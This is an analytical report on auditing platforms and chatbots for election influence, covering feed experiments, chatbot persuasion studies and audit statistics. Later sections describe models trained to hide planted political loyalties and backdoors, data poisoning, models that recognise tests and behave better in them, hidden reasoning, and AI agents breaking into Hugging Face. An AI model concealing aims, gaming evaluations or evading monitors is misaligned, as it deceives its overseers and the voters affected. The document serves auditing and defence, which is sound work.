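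By 28 February, Meta had removed ten ads for another video. That day, the video reappeared in a new ad on a different page, created the day before. The new ad ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts. Liberties, which monitored the same election, also found that Meta removed ads without acting against the pages or accounts behind them.

Reach figures need careful reading. The most widely seen "Dog Adventures" ad reached 158,687 accounts, more than twice the number of voters in the constituency. Meta counts accounts, which are not the same as voters, and infers their location. The figure shows that the ad spread widely, but not how many of those voters saw it. (The TISZA candidate won the seat.)

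The study relied on Meta's public Ad Library, which does not record when Meta classified an ad as political or whether users saw a label saying that a video was AI-generated. For some ads, the researchers could not tell whether Meta had removed them or they had expired. Outsiders have even less data on Google, because the company deleted its archive of political ads when it introduced the ban, as Liberties points out. An auditor with access to Meta's internal records could fill most of the gaps in the Ad Library by computing a digital fingerprint of every political video that Meta removed, then counting how often the same video ran again, on which pages and for how long.

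## Measuring whether exposure changes political views

The "Dog Adventures" page in Hungary attacked TISZA's candidate with AI-generated ads for 50 days, and the candidate still won. The ads may have lost TISZA votes, gained it sympathy or made no difference. Auditors cannot tell which from view counts, because a view only means that an ad reached someone's screen. Similarly, finding that a feed favours one party's posts, or that a chatbot describes one candidate more warmly than another, does not establish whether users' political views changed.

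Comparing people who saw a lot of a party's content with people who saw little gives only weak evidence about whether the content changed their views. People who already like a party click on its posts, and the software then shows them more, so their opinions may have shaped what they saw.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a changed feed or a comparison group. With enough people, the two groups are roughly alike in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the feed or from chance. Researchers should also register the outcomes they will test before they see any results, so that they cannot pick whichever survey answer happens to look significant.

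Detecting small effects requires large samples. If two candidates are tied and a changed feed gives one of them an extra percentage point of the vote, researchers need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If they also ask everyone about their vote beforehand, and the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at 0.9, they need only about 7,500 per group.

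### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran without X's cooperation. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

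About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the study, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who did not. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who did not.

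| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
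| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. On an index combining the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved people by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

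Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts from both feeds of several hundred participants. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common. News organisations accounted for about 11 percent of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with about 27 percent in the other, while political activists accounted for a larger share. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the algorithm was promoting whatever engaged people, which in that setting happened to be conservative content. In another country it could favour a different side.

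The finding is good evidence that a real feed changed users' opinions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The group that switched the algorithm on was small for detecting effects like these, and significant results from small samples tend to be overestimates. The true shift on the index could plausibly be between 0.04 and 0.21 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it, since Democrats' views barely moved. The experiment also took place about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and X has had three years since the experiment to change the software.

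### Meta's experiments in the 2020 election

Meta and a team of outside academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the November 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Yet the researchers found no significant difference in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

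In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced how much content 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36 percent of the content those users saw, compared with 54 percent in the comparison group. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had registered in advance, including dislike of the other party and opinions of the candidates.

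Other teams in the project removed reshared posts, removed political ads or paid people to stop using the platforms. The ad experiment lasted six weeks and included 25,925 Instagram users. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout. In the deactivation experiment, people received $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote. Leaving had no significant effect on polarisation, and Iyer reports that the data rule out changes in turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points. Leaving Facebook may have reduced self-reported votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers set in advance.

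#### Why X and Facebook gave different answers

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. Someone who switches the algorithm on discovers new accounts, follows some of them and keeps seeing their posts even after switching it off. Meta's researchers tested only switching it off, for people who might have spent years following accounts it had suggested.

The evidence from X supports this. At the end of the study, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds, whichever feed they had been using. Those who had switched the algorithm on had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in those feeds than those who had not. There was no such gap before the experiment. But only 599 people supplied feeds at the end, and people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways a survey misses, such as wanting more control over what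 they read.

The platforms differ too. About half the posts in the X study were political. On Facebook in 2020, political content made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, so reordering that feed mostly meant reordering posts about other things. (The two studies did not define political content in the same way, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.)

The results also conflict less than they appear to. Both studies found no effect on polarisation. On X, views about current events and policy priorities shifted by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, so their Facebook study could have missed an effect as large as most of those on X.

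The best test of the explanation based on which accounts users follow would be to assign new users at random to one feed or the other from their first day, but only a platform could easily do that. Ethical concerns also discourage researchers from testing the effects of added exposure. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, to avoid making anyone more extreme. Such caution is reasonable, but it means the evidence mostly concerns the effects of removing a possible cause of harm after years of use.

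### Research by permission

During the experiments, Meta changed its feed through 63 temporary "break-glass" measures introduced around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another Meta data set to show that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The comparison group's feed therefore contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

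This weakens the finding without reversing it. Guess and colleagues reported 41 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut the amount in the algorithmic feed by 24 percent throughout, the gap under normal conditions would have been about 22 percent. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and most of the measures' exact dates are not public. The null result on attitudes has the same limitation, because it comes from comparing a chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that Meta later withdrew.

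The terms of the collaboration caused a separate dispute. Meta paid for the research, though the academics took no money from the company. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds and could not censor findings. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison was the project's independent observer. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

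Wagner reported that the academics could not use the raw data on individual users, and that Meta refused when some wanted to invent and test new kinds of feed. One team was denied data on who was connected to whom, then learned after its paper had been accepted that another team had similar data. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Meta's staff recommended finishing the on-platform experiments first, and had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the order does not prove that Meta was protecting its image.

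A company's consent gives researchers large samples and accurate records of what people saw. Without it, Gauthier and colleagues had fewer participants, and could only ask most of them whether they had stuck to their assigned feed (85 percent said they mostly or always had). But a company that controls access can exclude the most awkward questions without altering any results. An auditor who relies on a study run with a company's consent should find out which designs the company turned down, and get a dated list of every change to the ranking during the study. The Commission's draft election guidelines propose a record of changes that would supply this list for the six months before a vote.

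### Reordering X from the outside

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a new feed ranking without asking the platform. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order about three seconds later. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

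A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved hostile posts lower in some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while comparison groups saw their normal feeds. The study was completed by 1,256 people.

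People rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. That makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the trend is only about 0.7 degrees a year. They ran the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure how long the change lasted.

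The method can show auditors which part of a feed matters. Switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not affect hostility between parties, but changing the number of hostile posts did. However, the extension works only in a desktop browser and can show only posts it has already collected from participants' feeds.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a study in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

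Across the conditions tested, people who had a conversation moved 9.4 points further than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

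Models probably persuade people by making many claims, and probably get more of them wrong when they produce them in bulk. The false claims themselves do not seem to make models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An auditor therefore cannot judge a chatbot's influence by its accuracy, because a chatbot that makes no factual errors could still change people's minds.

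Routine updates can also change how persuasive and accurate a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The two were the same model with different later training by OpenAI.

#### Effects on how people say they will vote

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans each exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Afterwards, those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. Those who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.2 points more likely than the other group to say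 they would vote for Trump.

The effects were larger in the 2025 elections in Canada (8.4 and 9.8 points for the two main candidates) and Poland (9.5 and 6.3 points). Perhaps Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Harris and Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising at less than one point of vote choice, and reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect on support for a candidate remained after a month.

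In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the chatbot that supported him, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told both to be truthful.

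Other researchers have tested how far these results extend. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI was more persuasive than selected and highly paid human experts, including elite debaters. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive or personalised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues agree about personalisation but found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. Earlier studies had far fewer participants than theirs and could easily have missed a difference of about 3 points. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's economic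 misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

All these chatbots had instructions to persuade, so the experiments show what a campaign or a government could do with a chatbot rather than what ChatGPT does when a voter asks it an ordinary question. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside a paid study, many people would end such a conversation after one message or never start it.

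### From one conversation to an election result

Suppose a popular chatbot starts arguing for Candidate A a month before an election in an American state with 5 million voters. The calculation below uses the results from Lin and colleagues and mostly worst-case assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask a chatbot about the election | 8 percent, as in the Pew survey | 400,000 people |
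| Share of them who use this chatbot and hear a full argument for A | All | 400,000 people |
| Increase in A's support among them, compared with a neutral chatbot | 1.53 points | 6,120 votes |
| Effect left on polling day | One third | 2,040 votes |
| People vote as they say they will, and A's rival does not respond | True for everyone | 2,040 votes |

The 1.53 points are half the 3.06-point difference between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots. Halving the difference assumes that each chatbot moved people equally far from where a neutral one would have left them. Using a third as the share of the effect that persists assumes that effects on voting intentions fade at the same rate as effects on support for a candidate.

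Candidate A gains 0.04 percentage points of the vote. Calculated the same way, A's rival loses about 1,480 votes, so the margin shifts toward A by about 3,500 votes. If only one conversation in ten contained a real argument for A, A's gain would fall to about 200 votes. If the effect were as large as it was for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland, the gain would rise to about 6,300 votes.

An auditor could conclude that a bias of this kind would not change most statewide results but could decide a very close one. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The auditor could not conclude that the chatbot had changed a particular result, because nobody can rerun the election without it. An auditor cannot make the same calculation for X's feed, because Gauthier and colleagues did not report an effect on votes that could be multiplied by the share of American adults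 who use the platform, about 21 percent.

The Digital Services Act covers "actual or foreseeable" effects on elections, so it does not require proof that votes changed. The auditor should report measured exposure separately from any estimate of how many votes changed, and list the assumptions behind that estimate. The auditor can assess the harm from wrong polling dates without a persuasion experiment, because a voter who turns up a day late cannot vote.

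To test whether a chatbot sways people without being told to, an auditor could randomly assign volunteers to discuss either the election or an unrelated subject with the ordinary product. With about 7,500 people in each group and the same before-and-after questions, finding no difference would rule out an average effect larger than about 0.7 percentage points on either candidate's support.

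## Searching a model for hidden political aims

An experiment like that measures the average effect across all participants, so it could miss a chatbot that favours a candidate only when it talks to certain voters. Suppose a chatbot discourages one party's supporters from voting, but only in one marginal constituency and only in the last week of a six-month campaign. If 1 percent of users live there, 30 percent of them support the party and 5 percent of questions about voting arrive in that week, the behaviour affects about 15 in 100,000 answers about voting. An auditor who draws these answers at random would need about 20,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing one affected answer, and might well take it for an ordinary mistake.

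In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think foreign states are the most likely to tamper with a model in secret, because they have strong motives, large budgets and experience of similar operations. They rate insiders as moderately likely and single out executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. An owner who wants to help a political party already has access to the model. An election auditor would also have to consider whether a government might pressure a company in its own country to help it stay in power. Banerjee and Aarne, who are writing about American national security, do not include this among their main threats.

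### Instruction, bias or concealed aim

A chatbot may favour a party because someone told it to in its standing instructions, because its training data left it with a political leaning that nobody intended, or because someone trained it to favour the party in certain circumstances and to hide this. Voters could see the same answer in all three cases.

A model's instructions are the easiest part to check because they are ordinary text. An auditor can read them, run the model with and without a suspect line, and compare the answers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, bypassing its normal review, and promised to publish the instructions from then on. Users noticed the change quickly because the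 answers were out of place. They would have been much slower to notice an instruction to mention one party's achievements first.

An unintended political bias usually appears across many subjects. Banerjee and Aarne say broad ideological bias is straightforward to detect, since evaluators can ask politically sensitive questions until a pattern emerges. It is harder to remove, because developers train models on trillions of text fragments and struggle to trace a bias to particular ones. A broad bias can also be deliberate, and testing the model will not show whether it was.

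Banerjee and Aarne classify concealed aims by how flexible they are. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a particular cue appears, such as a phrase. A secret loyalty makes it pursue someone's interests across many situations without a fixed cue. In June 2026 they judged that current models lacked the intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker in this way. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests the judgement may already be out of date, although that case did not involve a planted loyalty.

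| Evidence | Instruction | Unintended lean | Concealed aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the behaviour appears | Suddenly, after an edit | From release, on many subjects | Only in certain circumstances |
| Effect of removing the instructions | It stops | It continues | It continues |
| What complete records would show | The edit and who made it | No order or data meant to help the party | Data written to produce the behaviour |

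Auditors have to establish intent from the records. Two developers could produce equally biased models, one by accident and one by design, and an auditor with only the models could not tell which was which.

### Why nobody can search the whole model

Since no line of code contains a model's political lean, an auditor has to try inputs or interpret what happens inside.

Auditors cannot try every input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments can receive 10^50 different inputs of ten fragments. A tester who had tried a billion a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27. Most inputs are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The model's behaviour may also depend on the date, the user's location, earlier messages or a web page it has just read.

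Interpreting a model's internals has a different weakness, because an explanation of one answer may not hold for the next. An auditor might find that a chatbot drew on the parties' manifestos when it compared their housing policies, but it could rely on something else when a user mentions that she is undecided and lives in a marginal seat. Detectors have this problem too. Goyal and colleagues found that a probe that catches one kind of lie can do no better than guessing on another.

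### The auditing game of 2025

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a language model's hidden aim. They trained a model to pursue an aim and avoid revealing it, then asked four teams who did not know the aim to look for it. The aim, which was not political, was to get high marks from the system that scored the model's answers during training, whether or not those answers served the user.

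*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Goyal and colleagues report that the fourth team could only query the model through an API, which seems to be why it did not find the aim.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that asking the model directly about its aims did not work under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into simpler patterns, were more useful. People can label many of these patterns, such as one that appears when the text concerns elections. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model that has learned to hide its aims in its replies may reveal more when it writes as someone else.

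The game was easier than a real audit in some ways. The teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers had planted the aim partly through documents that described it, so anyone who could search the training data had a good chance of finding it. With one model and four teams, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the weights, the data or the teams' skill.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

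Human teams cannot repeat the same auditing game, so Sheshadri and colleagues built an AI agent to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another expressed scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation came up.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This produced 56 models. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

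| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 percent |
| A helper model that writes varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0 percent |
| A helper model that gets it to write users' messages | 53.2 percent |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of its replies | 51.6 percent |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 percent |
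| Adjusting its activations to make it more honest | 22.3 percent |

The three best tools do not need access to the model's internals. But they require control over the conversation's format that a chatbot's public website does not normally give users, so an auditor would still need the company's permission.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools led to worse results than chat alone. An auditor of a commercial chatbot would not know which group the chatbot resembled.

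Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped a lot. In one of the easier models, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which had picked out patterns related to AI governance. The agent did better still with a helper model that wrote varied openings, finding the scepticism in 15 runs.

The attempt to make models more honest failed. The adjusted models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. In a real audit for political bias, a false confession could lead to a public accusation that a company had rigged its chatbot to favor a party.

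The success rates do not count false alarms, and allowing ten guesses is generous. A regulator could do little with a list of ten suspected aims if nine were wrong. The rates may also overstate how often the agent would find a political aim, because they include behaviours such as flattery, which the models displayed in ordinary replies. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator would probably do better.

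### A planted loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger ran the test that most resembles an election scenario. They planted a loyalty to a particular politician in three sizes of the model Qwen 2.5. The loyalty affected the models' answers only in narrow circumstances, and the models otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then measured how often someone who could see only the outputs would notice the loyalty, depending on what that person already knew.

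Tests that didn't name the politician never revealed the loyalty, even when they included the circumstances that triggered it. Tests that named the politician but left out those circumstances did somewhat better. The most successful technique worked in 17 percent of attempts on one model, and two of the five techniques never worked on any of the three models. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, so small differences between techniques mean little.

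When automated auditors knew both the name and the circumstances, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50 percent of their conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations before the researchers had planted any loyalty. So an auditor who tested only the suspected beneficiary could accuse an innocent company. Running the same test with other politicians' names guards against this mistake. When Lamerton and Roger did this with one set of prompts on the middle-sized model, the behaviour appeared in 18 percent of attempts for the real beneficiary and 4 to 8 percent for four others.

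Election auditors have an advantage because the ballot paper lists the people most likely to benefit from a hidden aim. Checking six party leaders in 50 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 6,000 conversations. Checking 600 public figures in the same way would take 600,000. The shorter search fails if the beneficiary is not on the ballot, as with a foreign government that wants fewer people to vote, or if the auditor has not thought of the right circumstances.

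Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they were. When the planted material made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted, compared with one of the three when it made up about 3 percent.

A real attacker might need a far smaller share. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If those documents were among 100 million others, a random sample of 100,000 would have only a 22 percent chance of including any of them. The screening program would have to check every document, and both papers warn that attackers may be able to write material that looks harmless.

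### What interpretability can now deliver

Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine a model's internals, but suggest that these might succeed where questioning failed. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has become less ambitious and more practical since the auditing game. Anthropic's team used to aim to explain fully how its models work, in terms of components that people could understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a full explanation has proven difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

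*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's activations into text. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The copies are trained together to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals. On a benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool outperformed those without it and could succeed without the model's training data.

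The descriptions can include traits the model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. This could be useful in an election audit. If a chatbot gives different advice to supporters of different parties, its activations probably contain a guess about which party the user supports, even if the user never named one. An auditor who found such a guess could change the details that prompted it and see whether the advice changed.

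However, the training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the numbers, whether or not they are true. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods, and an auditor should do the same. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind form the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on its products, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. (A different approach, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described in April 2026, trains a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.)

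For now, an auditor can use these tools to find leads but not to certify that a model has no hidden aim. Even if the tools show nothing suspicious in 1,000 answers about an election, the model may have an aim that affects its answers only in circumstances the questions didn't involve.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. It weakens the evidence from a search that finds no hidden aims, because the model may behave differently with real users.

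Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the pattern in the model's activations associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. This only partly solved the problem, so the true rate may be higher.

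An auditor could once hope to learn whether a model suspected it was being tested by reading its written reasoning, but this is less dependable with more recent models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's internals indicated that it took the situation for a test, but it didn't write this down. Lindsey cites two later examples from the companies' safety reports. According to its system card, Anthropic's report of its test results, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

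None of these findings concerned politics, but political tests seem easy to recognise. Few voters ask a chatbot for 30 party positions in a row, or ask about two rival candidates in identical words. A model might answer such questions more even-handedly than it answers a voter complaining about her rent. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, so the auditor has to measure whether it does.

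The best way to make a political test realistic is probably to reuse real conversations. An auditor with access to logs can take messages that voters sent, change only the party's name and run them again. If the chatbot's refusal rates for two parties differ by 1 percentage point on a standard questionnaire but by 8 points on the replayed messages, the questionnaire has understated the difference. The model may have recognized the questionnaire as a test, or the voters' questions may be harder, but in either case the 8-point gap is the better guide to what voters experience. An auditor with access to the model's activations can also weaken those associated with recognizing a test, as Anthropic did, and see whether the political answers change.

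### Checks outside the model

Some attempts to rig a chatbot leave better evidence in the company's records, or in its employees' memories, than in the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict controls on who can alter a model, logs that nobody can edit, and records of where training data came from. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds staff interviews and governance records, such as those showing how the company made safety decisions.

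| Political risk | Why tests may miss it | Check that could reach it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee changes the instructions for a few hours on polling day | Nobody ran a test in those hours | A permanent log of every change | The employee can switch off the log |
| An owner orders staff to favour one party | The preference applies only to some voters | Staff interviews and a confidential channel to the auditor | Few people know, and they fear for their jobs |
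| A foreign state plants material in the training data | Nobody knows what brings out the behaviour | Data records and screening | The material looks harmless |
| The company gives the auditor a different model | The model under test is clean | Digital fingerprints of the weights | The company controls the comparison |

A checksum, or digital fingerprint, is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights almost certainly changes the checksum. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums as a defence against someone secretly swapping one model for another. If the checksum of the model the auditor tested matches that of the model on the machines that serve voters, the weights are the same. The auditor still has to check the model's instructions separately, because they are not part of the weights.

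Logs are most useful against intruders and junior staff. They are less useful against an owner, who can approve a change through the proper process. The log then shows only that an authorised person altered the training data on a given date, and the auditor has to ask people why. It would make sense to interview engineers separately, ask each who requested any work on political topics, and compare their answers with the log. A company could also make a secret order harder to carry out by requiring two people from different departments to approve any change that affects political answers.

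Whistleblowers should have a confidential way to report to someone outside the company, since the person under suspicion may run the company. They could report an order that was never written down. But they cannot report an intruder's tampering if no employee has noticed it, so an auditor should not treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing happened.

A company that discovers a planted political aim may have no legal duty to tell anyone. California's law on advanced AI, which is aimed at catastrophes, requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", as Goyal and colleagues point out. A chatbot quietly favouring one candidate for governor would not obviously qualify.

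Evaluators embedded in an AI company would be well placed to inspect its logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. The plan does not mention elections, but the same access would let them check who had altered a model or its instructions during a campaign.

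*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible. So auditors still have to take some of a company's records on trust. They can reduce the risk by having the company send them a copy of each log entry on the day it is made, so that nobody can rewrite the record after the vote.

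## Forming and publishing the audit opinion

After collecting logs, test results and interviews, auditors must use them to reach a separate conclusion on each legal duty. Under the European Commission's audit rules, they must choose their criteria, materiality threshold and tests before starting work, and their report must describe any later changes. The threshold can be a number or a description.

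Suppose the threshold for a chatbot is serious errors in 1 percent of its answers about voting, and the auditor grades 1,000 independent answers. At 95 percent confidence, four errors or fewer show that the true rate is below 1 percent, and 16 or more show that it is above. With five to 15 errors the auditor cannot tell, and has to test more answers or explain in the report why there is no conclusion. (The 95 percent is an assumption, since the rules give no figure for reasonable assurance.)

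A test like this is only part of the evidence on how diligently the company dealt with electoral risks. The auditor must also examine whether the company's risk assessment considered regional and linguistic differences, and whether the company tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. For each countermeasure, the auditor must compare how the company dealt with the risk before and after introducing it. This comparison requires starting figures, which most companies leave out of their published risk assessments.

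A conclusion of "positive with comments" still means that the company complied. The overall opinion matches the worst individual conclusion, so a platform that sends users incomplete notices gets the same negative opinion as one that ignored an election. If a company broke a duty for only part of the year, the auditor must document this in the report, which matters when that part was the week before a vote.

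### The accountants' risk model

The rules require auditors to consider inherent risk, control risk and detection risk, but give no formula for combining them. Accountants traditionally multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a breach exists and that both the company's controls and the auditor miss it. It does not include the chance of wrongly accusing a company that complied. If an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent and estimates inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125. The auditor's tests may therefore miss a breach no more than one time in eight.

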